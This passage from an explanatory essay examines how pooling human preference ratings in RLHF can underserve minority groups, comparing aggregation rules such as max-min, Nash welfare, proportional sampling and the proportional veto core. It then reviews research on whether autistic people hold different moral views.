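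π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) × exp(r(y) / c).

The odds of a hedged answer are the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap / c). If the starting odds are even and c is 0.1, the multiplier is exp(9.7), so the odds of a hedged answer are about 16,000 to 1. If ten thousand people sent the request, the expected number of blunt answers would be less than one.

Strong optimisation causes much of this harm. With c at 1, the assistant would give the hedged answer 72.5% of the time, which matches the raters' choices. With c at 0.1, the assistant would rarely give even a large minority's preferred answer. If 30% of raters belonged to the blunt group, raters overall would choose the hedged answer 57.5% of the time, but the assistant would favour it by about 21 to 1 and give the blunt answer less than 5% of the time.

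The two answers would tie if the blunt group reached 40%, not 50%, because its members choose more consistently. Pooling in effect treats consistency as strength of feeling, which is a questionable way to compare people's satisfaction, since someone can consistently pick the slightly better answer and hardly care which one they get.

When there are more than two candidate answers, pooled training behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that an idealised reward model with unlimited data ranks answers by how often a random rater prefers them to a random alternative. This favours answers that nearly everyone can tolerate over answers that some people love and others hate. It can protect a minority from answers it detests, but critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards blandness, which puts blunt answers at a disadvantage. Many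 developers also take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training and discard the split as noise, so the minority's votes never reach the reward model.

These losses can accumulate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user may be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once, and then gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If each minority were 10% of people and the traits were unrelated, one person in a thousand would be in all three minorities, but 27% would be in at least one.

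The same paper cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. It acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, which produce scores by a probabilistic method, and draws the more modest conclusion that every way of combining conflicting preferences involves a value judgment. Baum reaches the same conclusion, and the arithmetic above supports it, because counting each choice once favoured consistent raters and large groups.

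### The max-min rule

Chakraborty and colleagues propose choosing the behaviour that is best for whichever group fares worst. They motivate this max-min rule with what they call an impossibility result, a lower bound on how much a group loses when the developer trains on pooled scores instead of the group's own. The bound is a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε is how much further the group's choices are from a comparison group's than any other group's choices are. In the example, ε is 0.8 − 0.05, or 0.75, so ε(1 − η) is 0.675 for the blunt group and 0.075 for the majority.

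The bound depends far more on how unusual a group is than on how small it is. Shrinking the blunt group from 10% to 1% raises 1 − η only from 0.90 to 0.99. The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of an answer's features. It shows that one pooled reward model can't fully serve a distinctive group, but not that any other method can.

The method first sorts raters into groups using a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way of finding hidden groups in data. The developer starts with several rough reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, then retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, repeating the assignment and retraining until the assignments settle. The developer then trains the assistant, at every step finding the group whose reward model gives it the lowest average score and adjusting the assistant to raise that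 score.

Suppose each person's satisfaction is 1 if they get their preferred answer and 0 if they don't. If the assistant gives the hedged answer with probability p, the majority's average satisfaction is p and the minority's is 1 − p. The max-min rule maximizes the lower of the two, which means setting p to 0.5. Compared with always hedging, this raises the blunt group's satisfaction from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average across all raters from 0.9 to 0.5. The result doesn't depend on the minority's size, so a group of 0.1% would also get its preferred answer half the time.

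The even split depends on the 0-to-1 scale, which the raters' choices don't establish. One could try using each group's own Bradley-Terry scores to measure satisfaction instead. If the answer a group dislikes counts as zero, the majority's satisfaction is 1.39p and the minority's is 2.94(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.68, so the assistant hedges about two thirds of the time. The minority has the stronger preference but gets its answer less often, because each blunt answer adds more to its satisfaction.

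If each group's preferred answer counts as zero instead, and anything else as a loss, the losses are 1.39(1 − p) and 2.94p, and the assistant should hedge only 32% of the time. Both versions fit the raters' choices equally well, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores, not the zero point. A developer who wants to help the worst-off group must therefore decide whether that means the group that gains least or the group that loses most. Scanlon's test, which also gives priority to the heaviest burden, requires people to judge how heavy each burden is, and a record of which answer someone clicked doesn't include that judgment.

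Chakraborty and colleagues ran a small experiment on film reviews with GPT-2, an early language model. They created artificial preferences, with 80% of the feedback favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short, whereas an answer about the draft report can't be both fully hedged and fully blunt.

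In a larger experiment, the researchers used the language model GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' ratings and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Correct for majority | Correct for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
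| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At ratios of 2 to 1 and above, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Most of the loss in accuracy came as soon as one group outnumbered the other, which suggests that a modest imbalance among annotators may cause much of the harm.

The researchers then trained assistants based on Tulu2-7B, a mid-sized open model, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. For one pair of groups, the assistant trained at a ratio of 10 to 1 won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min assistant won 57.5% and 60%. The majority appears to have lost nothing, but this doesn't show that a minority can be protected without loss to the majority, because both groups can gain over an untuned model if the answers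 simply get better. The test also used only 50 instructions, and no humans rated the answers.

Later work has looked for less extreme methods. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, warn that using only the lowest score may be too conservative. *APPA* (2026) adds that this approach discards the other groups' scores at each step and can stall learning once the worst-off group improves. Both papers favour giving more weight to groups that training has served badly, then evening out the weights as the scores converge. Srewa and colleagues also use a formula with an adjustable setting. The formula gives the average score when the setting is zero and approaches the lowest score as the setting becomes very negative, so a developer can choose any point between the two.

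Another compromise is to maximise the product of the groups' satisfaction, known as Nash welfare. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares this with maximising the average and with max-min, and finds that the data needed grows at the same rate for all three, so the choice between them depends mainly on social goals. With satisfaction running from 0 to 1, the product p(1 − p) is again highest at an even split. If each rater counts equally, rather than each group, the quantity to maximise becomes p^0.9 × (1 − p)^0.1, which is highest at p = 0.9. Doubling one group's scale changes neither result, but moving its zero point changes both.

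### Answers in proportion to group size

Picking a rater at random and giving the answer that rater likes best is a much simpler procedure that also produces the 90-to-10 split. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, take it as the model of proportional treatment, because a group's favourite answer appears in proportion to the group's share of raters. By contrast, if 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, ordinary training without a drift penalty produces the first every time.

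Random dictatorship uses only people's favourites, so it does not need to compare satisfaction between people. This avoids the problem with zero points, but it also ignores how strongly people feel. A 10% group gets its favourite answer one time in ten, whether the hedged answer leaves its members unable to act on the advice or merely seems wordy to them.

Proportional treatment of a group also does not mean good treatment of its members. A worker who wants blunt answers gets one only 10% of the time, and a worker who wants hedged answers gets a blunt one just as often. On the 0-to-1 scale, average satisfaction is 0.82, lower than if the assistant always hedged. The method suits requests for story ideas, where variety is valuable in itself. It would be an odd way to decide whether to refuse a request, because the same request might be granted one day and refused the next. It would also represent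 cruel views in proportion to their support unless the developer excluded them first.

Proportional sampling is also harder to carry out than it sounds. Kim and colleagues assume that each rater has a fixed ranking, but the raters in the example don't always make the same choice. A developer who mistook each answer's share of the pooled choices for the size of the group that prefers it would give blunt answers 27.5% of the time. Of those 27.5 percentage points, 18 come from members of the majority who chose the blunt answer on that occasion.

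With three or more answers, pairwise choices don't determine how many people have each answer as their favourite, even if everyone chooses consistently, because different populations can produce identical totals. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on each answer's share of favourites. If an answer wins only 20% of the choices in its worst matchup, at most 20% of people can have it as their favourite. Their method gives each answer a probability proportional to its upper limit.

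In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary training chose films that beat a random alternative 78% of the time, but some groups never got their favourite. A proportional method's choices won only 60% of the time, but the group that fared worst still got on average 49% of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable, because no rule can both guarantee every group part of its share and always choose an option that beats each of the others by majority vote.

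### A veto that grows with the group

Sampling satisfies different people with different answers, but a written principle needs a single text. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues apply the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed around 1981. It gives every group of voters a limited power to block options, in proportion to its size.

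A coalition T of the n voters can block an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − |T|/n of all the options. A coalition of 30% of voters can therefore block an option only if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives, making up more than 70% of the total. The core consists of the options that no coalition can block.

In the example with two answers, the 10% who like bluntness cannot block the hedged answer. They would have to prefer more than 90% of the options to it, and the blunt answer is only half of the options. The majority can block the blunt answer because it only has to prefer more than 10% of the options to it. With two options, the rule therefore gives the same result as majority voting.

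A group gains power only as the number of options grows. To block an option, a 3% group must prefer more than 97% of the options to it. An option can't be better than itself, so if there are m options, the group can prefer at most m − 1 of them to the one it wants to block. The fraction (m − 1)/m exceeds 0.97 only when there are at least 34 options. With exactly 34, the group can block only an option that every member ranks last. If a sixth of the group disagrees, the remaining 2.5% need at least 41 options.

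This blocking power is weak but may be useful. With eleven drafts of an answer about the report, the blunt raters could remove the most evasive draft if they all ranked it last, but they couldn't make the assistant adopt the bluntest one. The result might be a draft that opens with "cut pages four to nine" and then explains what works, which both groups can accept. The rule uses only rankings, so nobody has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. It also doesn't require naming groups in advance, unlike group-aware consensus, which multiplies rates of agreement across opinion groups. An intolerant 30% has as much blocking power as any other 30%, but no group can block every option.

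A small group's power depends heavily on where the options come from. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes a neutral statement 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. If the minority makes up more than 1% of voters, it can block the insult, because nearly all the alternatives are better. By contrast, they say, the voting rule in the Habermas Machine, a system for drafting group statements, would let a slight majority choose the insult. But if 98% of the drafts are hedged, the blunt raters can remove only the hedged drafts they like least. Whoever writes the drafts therefore has power that no voter has, and Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the options broadly acceptable.

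In their experiments, a language model wrote 100 statements on each of six political topics from the viewpoints of 100 invented personas, then ranked the statements on each persona's behalf. A veto-based method given only 20 statements and 20 voters nearly always chose a statement that no coalition in the full set could block. The researchers measured failures by the share of voters one would have to ignore to remove every objection. On abortion, that share averaged 0.08% for the veto method and 8.7% for choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings.

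They also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement from the topic alone. This worked fairly well for the mixed population, but when all the voters were conservative personas, the failure measure on abortion rose to about 28%, compared with 0.13% for the veto method. The model's compromise suited the general public better than a group with unusual views. A developer who asks a model to write something everybody could accept, instead of consulting people, runs the same risk.

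### Groups that nobody has labelled

Max-min training requires knowing which raters belong to the same group, but raters aren't labeled by whether they prefer hedged or blunt answers. The pooled rate of 0.725 doesn't show that there are two groups, because it would be the same if every rater chose the hedged answer 72.5% of the time and there were no minority to protect.

Asking each rater twice helps reveal groups with different preferences. If everyone were alike and the two choices were independent, 7.6% of raters would choose the blunt answer both times, since 0.275 squared is 0.076. With the two groups in the example, the figure is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.95², or 12.6%. Halpern and colleagues report a more general result in their survey. With one comparison per person, a developer can't tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain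 conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of rater. This inexpensive change in how companies collect ratings could reveal groups that many more single ratings would miss.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a developer looks for groups and trains a reward model for each. The researchers simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed and one technical, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. They made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. The researchers then converted the text into numerical vectors, sorted these into three clusters without using the true groups, and fitted a separate reward model to each cluster.

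A single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly overall, with group accuracy ranging from 40.3% to 56.2%. Separate models raised overall accuracy to 67.9% and cut the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6. Accuracy rose by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the two groups whose choices the single model had predicted poorly, and by 7.3 points for the other group.

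The result is weaker evidence about minorities than it seems. The researchers call one group the majority and the others minorities, but all three had 20 members, so the study can't show that larger groups outweigh smaller ones. The single reward model did worse than guessing between two answers, which suggests that it learned little that carried over to new raters, so some of the improvement may come from replacing a poor model. The reward models were simple statistical ones (logistic regressions), and the researchers trained no assistant on them. The clusters matched the true groups only partly, scoring 0.443 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. The study does show that groups with conflicting tastes can do better with separate models even when the sorting is rough.

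Other researchers try to avoid sorting annotators into groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. If 90% of annotators prefer the hedged answer, the reward models that score it higher should carry 90% of the weight. The developer can then sample from the set, show users several answers, or let them choose the model that suits them. The method doesn't assume that people who share a demographic label share preferences, which Halpern and colleagues note is often false.

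The method can still leave out a small group. One of the paper's theorems shows that a developer can exclude extreme views by removing "outlier" reward models, which disagree unusually often with the population, and keep the set nearly accurate. Suppose that the raters in the example never wavered and that the developer removed the blunt reward model. The set would predict that 100% of people prefer the hedged answer when the truth is 90%. The paper measures error by squaring this difference, which gives only 0.01, so a set of reward models can score well while leaving out a tenth of the population. The definition of an outlier also depends only on how often a view differs from other people's, so it can't distinguish a cruel view from a harmless preference for plain speech.

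When researchers do divide people into groups, the dividing line can be arbitrary. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, studied 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which people rated the help they received. They placed users in the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were high, which left 18.6% of conversations in the minority. They acknowledge that there is no accepted rule for this division. Their minority consists of people who were often dissatisfied, for whatever reason, and a different cut-off would change its membership. Both groups gave high ratings more often to emotional support than to practical suggestions and information, though the gap was wider in the minority.

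The max-min rule can fail to protect people whose group is badly drawn. Suppose a developer treats autistic raters as one group, but half of them prefer blunt answers and half prefer hedged ones. On the 0-to-1 scale, the group's average satisfaction is 0.5 whatever the assistant does, because each answer that pleases one half displeases the other. The rule therefore doesn't require any blunt answers. The assistant can hedge every time, and the developer can still truthfully report that it maximised the satisfaction of the worst-off group. The autistic people who wanted blunt answers would have been better off in a group defined by that preference.

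### Different answers for different groups

All the rules so far choose one pattern of answers for everybody. An assistant that knows which kind of answer each user prefers can give hedged answers to one group and blunt answers to the other, so everyone's satisfaction is 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for assistants that have this information from settings or memory.

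The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap, since a user can be both autistic and a manager. Treating every combination separately would quickly become impractical, because 20 groups can produce about a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one system that accounts for all of a user's memberships. They prove that, given enough data, no single fixed mix of answers would be much more popular on average within any listed group than the system's answers.

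In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, a method that took groups into account gave the worst-off group about 93% of the satisfaction it would have got from the best fixed mix for that group. A method that ignored groups gave the worst-off group about 78%. These percentages depend on putting everyone's satisfaction on the same 0-to-1 scale. The comparisons used in training can't show whether that scale is right, and the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer, the less their choices reveal about how much they care.

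The guarantee also applies to a group's average, so it is strongest when nearly all members share a favourite answer and weaker for a group as varied as autistic people. If a developer samples the general public, a group that makes up 1% of users needs ten times as many comparisons as a 10% group for the same accuracy, because so few of the people sampled belong to it. Recruiting directly from the smaller group could save money, but it would have a tenth as many people as the 10% group to supply the same number of ratings.

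## Studies of whether autistic people hold different moral views

A rule that protects a group's moral preferences has little effect if the group has the same preferences as everyone else. Psychologists have compared the moral judgments of autistic and non-autistic people since at least the 1990s, usually in studies with a few dozen participants. The two groups agree far more than they differ. Most of the differences found are small or appear only with certain methods.

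### Care, fairness and the other foundations

According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, people everywhere build their moral codes on the same few concerns. Care means concern for the vulnerable and a dislike of harm. Fairness means giving people what they are owed. Loyalty means putting one's own group first, Authority means respecting leaders and social order, and Sanctity means protecting some things from contamination and degradation. Voters on the left tend to stress Care and Fairness, while voters on the right give the other three more weight than the left does.

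In *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* (2024), Greenberg, Holt and colleagues, including Haidt, measured these concerns in 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults, a much larger sample than in most studies in the field. Participants rated how relevant considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, and how much they agreed with a series of moral statements. The researchers used the answers to score each person from 0 to 5 on each foundation.

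The researchers analysed women and men separately. Converting their test statistics into standard deviations, a common unit for gaps between groups, gives these approximate results.

| Foundation | Autistic women compared with other women | Autistic men compared with other men |
|---|---|---|
| Care | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Fairness | Higher by 0.35 | No significant difference |
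| Loyalty | Lower by 0.34 | No significant difference |
| Authority | Lower by 0.28 | No significant difference |
| Sanctity | No significant difference reported | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, attributing lower Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity to "autistic people or those with a systemizing cognitive profile", but autistic men did not differ from other men on any foundation, and neither sex showed a significant gap on Sanctity. Greenberg and colleagues call most of the differences small and conclude that autistic people's moral foundations are not radically different. The result for Care is probably the most useful, because it contradicts the old view of autistic people as indifferent to others.

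The researchers also compared each person's Fairness and Care scores. Autistic women, autistic men and non-autistic men all rated Fairness higher, whereas non-autistic women rated Care higher. The preference for Fairness was strongest in autistic men, at about half a standard deviation, and about half that size in autistic women and non-autistic men. Preferring Fairness over Care is therefore not unique to autistic people, though autism may strengthen the preference.

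Some of these gaps may have nothing to do with autism. The autistic participants volunteered through two Cambridge websites between 2013 and 2015 and reported their own diagnoses. The researchers did not preregister the study (publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand), and they did not ask these participants about politics. High Fairness with low Loyalty and Authority is roughly what one would expect of left-wing people, so if the autistic women who volunteered were further left than the other women, politics could explain the whole pattern.

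Despite this, the paper's conclusion mentions autistic people's "attraction to libertarian politics". The evidence comes from a separate group of 7,595 website visitors, whose diagnoses nobody recorded. Some had a much stronger drive to analyse and build rule-based systems, which the researchers call systemizing, than to understand and respond to other people's feelings. Among these people, 17% of men and 10% of women called themselves libertarian, while about two thirds called themselves liberal. Autistic people score high on systemizing on average, but it doesn't follow that they vote like other systemizers.

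### Rules, manners and disgust

*Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (Dempsey, Moore and colleagues, 2022) compared the moral judgements of 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children aged 8 to 12. The researchers expected autistic children to care more than others about authority and purity. They showed the children illustrated stories about a child who punched someone, took all the cookies or gave away a club's secret password. They asked whether each act was bad, how bad it was, and whether the child in the story deserved punishment. Six autistic adults had helped adapt the questions.

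Autistic children and the other children gave similar ratings on all five foundations. They clearly differed only on four harmless breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school or eating soup with a fork. On a scale from 0 to 20, autistic children rated these breaches 8.5 on average, while the other children rated them 4.3. When autistic children thought a breach was bad, they recommended punishment 77% of the time, compared with 32% for the other children.

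Dempsey and colleagues suggest that autistic children answer this way because adults often correct them for this kind of breach, which teaches them to expect that others will be punished too. If so, the answers reflect how people have treated the children more than what the children believe, and may not show that they value rules for their own sake. When the researchers interviewed six children from each group, the autistic children appealed to rules and consequences less often than the others. Some of the non-autistic children gave longer reasons that made little sense, such as that they shouldn't wear pyjamas to school because they might have to swim in them.

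The study was too small to detect subtle differences. Many children also gave the breaches of authority the highest possible rating, which left no room for one group to be stricter than the other. The groups also differed in ways other than autism, since the autistic children had lower verbal scores and about a third of them had ADHD.

Evidence of a stronger concern with purity comes mainly from adults. Zalla (2011) tested whether autistic adults distinguish immoral acts from unconventional and disgusting ones. According to Dempsey and colleagues, the autistic adults judged disgusting acts, such as drinking tomato soup from the bowl at a dinner party, to be as wrong as harmful ones, while non-autistic adults judged them less wrong. Dempsey and colleagues suggest that Zalla's finding may have depended on using only two stories of each type, or that the difference emerges only after childhood.

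Disgust could plausibly affect moral judgment. *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* (Jayashankar and Aziz-Zadeh, 2023), a review of the research, describes experiments in which bad smells or dirty rooms made non-autistic people's moral judgments harsher. It also cites work suggesting that about half of autistic young people have unusual sensitivity to physical disgust, in some cases lower than usual. A link between disgust and moral judgment in autistic people remains largely a guess. Greenberg and colleagues, whose study had by far the most participants, found no significant difference on Sanctity.

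### Accidents and failed attempts

Suppose a woman stirs white powder from a jar marked "sugar" into a friend's coffee, and the powder turns out to be poison. Most people blame her less than they would blame someone who tried to poison the friend but used sugar by mistake. Judging these cases requires weighing what a person meant to do against what happened. Many autistic people find it harder to work out what others are thinking, so researchers predicted that they would give intentions less weight.

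Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) studied moral judgment in autistic adults without intellectual disabilities in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out other people's beliefs and intentions.) According to a review by Margoni and Surian (2016), *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, the autistic adults failed to distinguish accidental harm from failed attempts to harm, and judged the accidents more harshly than non-autistic adults did. Other studies in the review also found that autistic adults considered accidental harm more deserving of punishment.

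Not every study has repeated this finding. *Integrating intention and context*, a comparison of about 30 adults with and without Asperger syndrome (a former diagnosis that is now part of autism), found no group difference in judgments of accidental, attempted or intentional harm. Jayashankar and Aziz-Zadeh describe a later study by Margoni and others in which autistic children could judge by intention. That study attributed earlier failures to the children's trouble holding back a first reaction to the bad outcome. *Narrative discourse comprehension in Greek-speaking children with autism spectrum disorder* calls the connection between theory of mind and moral judgment in autism "far from clear". It points to autistic children who did worse than their peers on a demanding theory of mind test but could still detect a character's immoral intention.

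The way a story is told also seems to affect moral judgments. In *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures*, autistic adults recommended more punishment for accidents when the harm was described in emotional language than in plain language. Non-autistic adults showed this effect only when the harm was intentional. This suggests that some autistic people understand that the harm was accidental but react strongly to the victim's suffering. Jayashankar and Aziz-Zadeh add that autistic people may need a story to state the character's intentions explicitly, and that they judge more strictly when those intentions are vague. Non-autistic researchers presumably write most of these stories, so a mismatch between writer and reader of the kind the double empathy problem describes could look like a difference in values.

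The same thing could happen in annotation. If a developer asks raters how an assistant should reply to someone who "accidentally" shared a colleague's secret, autistic raters may disagree with other raters about whether the person meant to share it, but agree on how the assistant should reply in either case. The developer could remove that disagreement by describing the case more clearly, but not by giving autistic raters' votes more weight.

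### Killing one person to save several

Another set of studies uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which a participant can save several people only by killing one. Most people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but would refuse to push someone in front of it to save them. Philosophers call the choice to sacrifice the one person utilitarian, because it aims at the best total outcome.

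Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, gave 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults twelve moral dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others and six practical problems with no moral content, and asked "Would you do it?" each time. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. In the dilemmas that required direct physical force, autistic participants chose the sacrifice about 12 percentage points less often, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anything from 27 points less often to 4 points more often. The study is too small to show that the groups think alike. Its results do count against the stereotype that autistic people are cold and calculating, as does the finding that autistic participants reported stronger emotions than the others in response to every kind of story,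 including the practical problems.

*Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment* reports the opposite, that autistic adults chose the utilitarian option more often than others and felt less emotion about it. Patil and colleagues think alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, may explain the conflicting results. It affects about 10% of the general population but 40% to 65% of autistic people. In their study, 7 of the 15 autistic participants had it at a clinical level, and none of the non-autistic participants did.

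Their analysis separated the two traits. People with more autistic traits tended to find tense social situations more distressing, and those who felt this distress were less willing to kill. People with more alexithymia tended to feel less concern for the victim and were more willing to kill. Two groups of autistic people could give opposite answers on average just because one included more people with alexithymia. The researchers acknowledge that these estimates are unstable with so few participants, although a simpler analysis gave the same pattern.

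Brewer, Marsh and colleagues had already compared autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia* (2015). According to Patil and colleagues, earlier work on this question found that alexithymia predicted moral judgments in non-autistic people but not in autistic people, who may have relied less on emotion and more on rules. Alexithymia is therefore only a possible explanation. If it is right, a developer interested in how people weigh one life against five would learn more by asking raters about alexithymia than about autism.

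### Generosity and speaking up at work

Questionnaires and dilemmas record what people say they value. In *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025) instead studied how 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults divided money between themselves and six other people, ranging from the person they felt closest to (distance 1) to a complete stranger (distance 100). The researchers told participants that they would pay out a random selection of these choices.

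The researchers converted each set of choices into an angle, with a higher angle meaning more generosity. They subtracted 50 from the average amount given to the other person and from the average amount kept, divided the first result by the second, and took the arctangent. Someone who gave 73 and kept 83 would score arctan(23/33), or about 35 degrees. Towards the closest person, the autistic group averaged 39.6 degrees and the non-autistic group 40.5. At distance 50, which stood for someone they had met but whose name they had forgotten, the autistic group averaged 20.4 degrees and the non-autistic group 7.8. The gap at distance 50 was 0.78 standard deviations, more than twice as large as any in the table above.

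After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only at distance 50. But two earlier studies, in Japan and Germany, had also found that autistic adults were more generous to people they weren't close to, which makes this one of the better-supported differences in the field. A study of autistic adolescents and young adults had found that they were less generous to close friends and family. Forbes and colleagues ruled out that their participants simply repeated the same choice. They suggest that some autistic people apply fairness norms more consistently, but they have not yet tested that explanation.

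Hartman and Hartman (2024), in *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace*, asked 33 autistic and 34 non-autistic employees how likely they would be to act if they saw inefficiency or misconduct at work. They also surveyed participants on moral disengagement, the habit of persuading oneself that ethical standards don't apply in a given case. One item says that people can't be blamed for technically wrong acts if all their friends are doing the same. On a scale from 1 to 5, autistic employees averaged 1.4 and non-autistic employees 1.9. In both groups, people who scored higher said they would be less likely to act.

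Hartman and Hartman conclude that autistic adults are less likely to behave unethically in general. The study doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it measured stated beliefs and intentions rather than behaviour at work. The autistic employees were also older than the others (36 on average, compared with 23) and more likely to be women (70%, compared with 47%). People may well become less willing to excuse misconduct as they get older, whether or not they are autistic.

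### Deficit, difference or advantage

Researchers who agree on how autistic people answer moral questions can still disagree on whether those answers show a failing. Margoni and Surian treat a focus on outcomes over intentions as a sign of immature moral judgment, and suggest that training in theory of mind might improve it. *'Mind blindness' affects moral reasoning in autism*, on the news site The Transmitter, reports that Bernier, a psychiatry researcher at the University of Washington, went further. He took Moran and colleagues' result to mean that the ability to reason about such cases is "not just delayed, but absent entirely". Hartman and Hartman list the same focus on outcomes among the signs that autistic people are less biased and more rational than others. Dempsey and colleagues set out to describe autistic children's morality as different, without ranking it as better or worse.

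Margoni and Surian also see a deficit when autistic children judge simple cases as other children do. They argue that the autistic children may be relying on visible outcomes and the victim's tears instead of on intentions. That could be true, but then neither agreement nor disagreement with other children would count in the autistic children's favour.

In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2021), Hu, Pereira and colleagues studied decisions that would benefit both the participant and a bad cause. Autistic participants seemed to follow a rule of refusing to serve a bad cause, which many people would call integrity. Two versions of the abstract describe autism in different words, though the data are the same. The published version opens by describing autism in general as involving a "core difference" in theory of mind, which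 extends to "alterations" in moral judgment. The version that a French business school lists uses "core deficit" and "perturbations" instead.

Choosing between these readings requires a standard of good moral judgment, which an experiment can't supply. The choice also depends on the question being asked. Someone who ignores intentions when deciding whether the woman with the sugar jar is wicked has made a mistake. But if the question is who should pay for the friend's hospital treatment, the outcome matters a great deal, and the woman's innocence may not settle it. A developer who discards autistic raters' answers as errors has assumed the deficit reading, and one who recruits autistic people because they are supposedly more honest has assumed the advantage reading.

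There is also evidence against the belief that autistic people are unusually rational. Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, compared 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults of similar age, gender and non-verbal ability. On a scale from 20 to 100, the autistic group rated its own use of intuition at 57 and the non-autistic group at 73, a gap of one standard deviation. The groups rated their own rationality about equally. When judging which of two children in a story was better or worse, both groups relied to a similar extent on how the children had behaved.

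Despite the paper's title, one objective test showed a difference. Participants answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The typical autistic participant gave the tempting answer four times and the typical non-autistic participant twice, so the autistic group was more intuitive by this measure. Bastan and colleagues suggest that the stereotype of autistic people as overly logical may have influenced how participants described themselves.

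If autistic people's descriptions of their own reasoning can differ from how they reason, their descriptions of their own values might also be inaccurate. That would weaken the evidence from the questionnaire studies, including the one by Greenberg and colleagues, which relied entirely on such descriptions. Non-autistic people's self-descriptions may be no more accurate. A developer would do better to ask people to judge particular cases than to ask whether they care more about fairness or loyalty.

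### Where autistic people's morality comes from

Philosophers have used autism to examine the old question of what makes people act morally. Rationalists, who follow Immanuel Kant, say it is reason, while sentimentalists, who follow David Hume, say it is feeling for others. *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality* (Coelho, Bonatti and colleagues, 2022) traces the recent dispute to the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, who argued for the rationalist side by comparing autistic people with psychopaths.

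Kennett reasoned that psychopaths and autistic people both lack full empathy in some way, yet psychopaths are indifferent to other people's rights and needs while autistic people are often conscientious. A lack of empathy therefore can't by itself explain why psychopaths are amoral. Kennett thinks autistic people are committed to doing the right thing, which leads them to work out rules and follow them. The main example is Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer who saw someone sobbing, thought about what to do, and decided to touch the person. Sinclair then adopted a rule of comforting crying people by touching them.

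Sentimentalists reply that Kennett fails to distinguish two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone feels, and affective empathy is being moved by it. Autistic people often find cognitive empathy difficult, while psychopaths are capable of it but lack affective empathy. Mara Bollard argues that Sinclair used reason to find a rule for responding to the sobbing, but did so because it was upsetting to see. Victoria McGeer accepts that many autistic people live by rules but says that emotion explains why some rules matter to them more than others.

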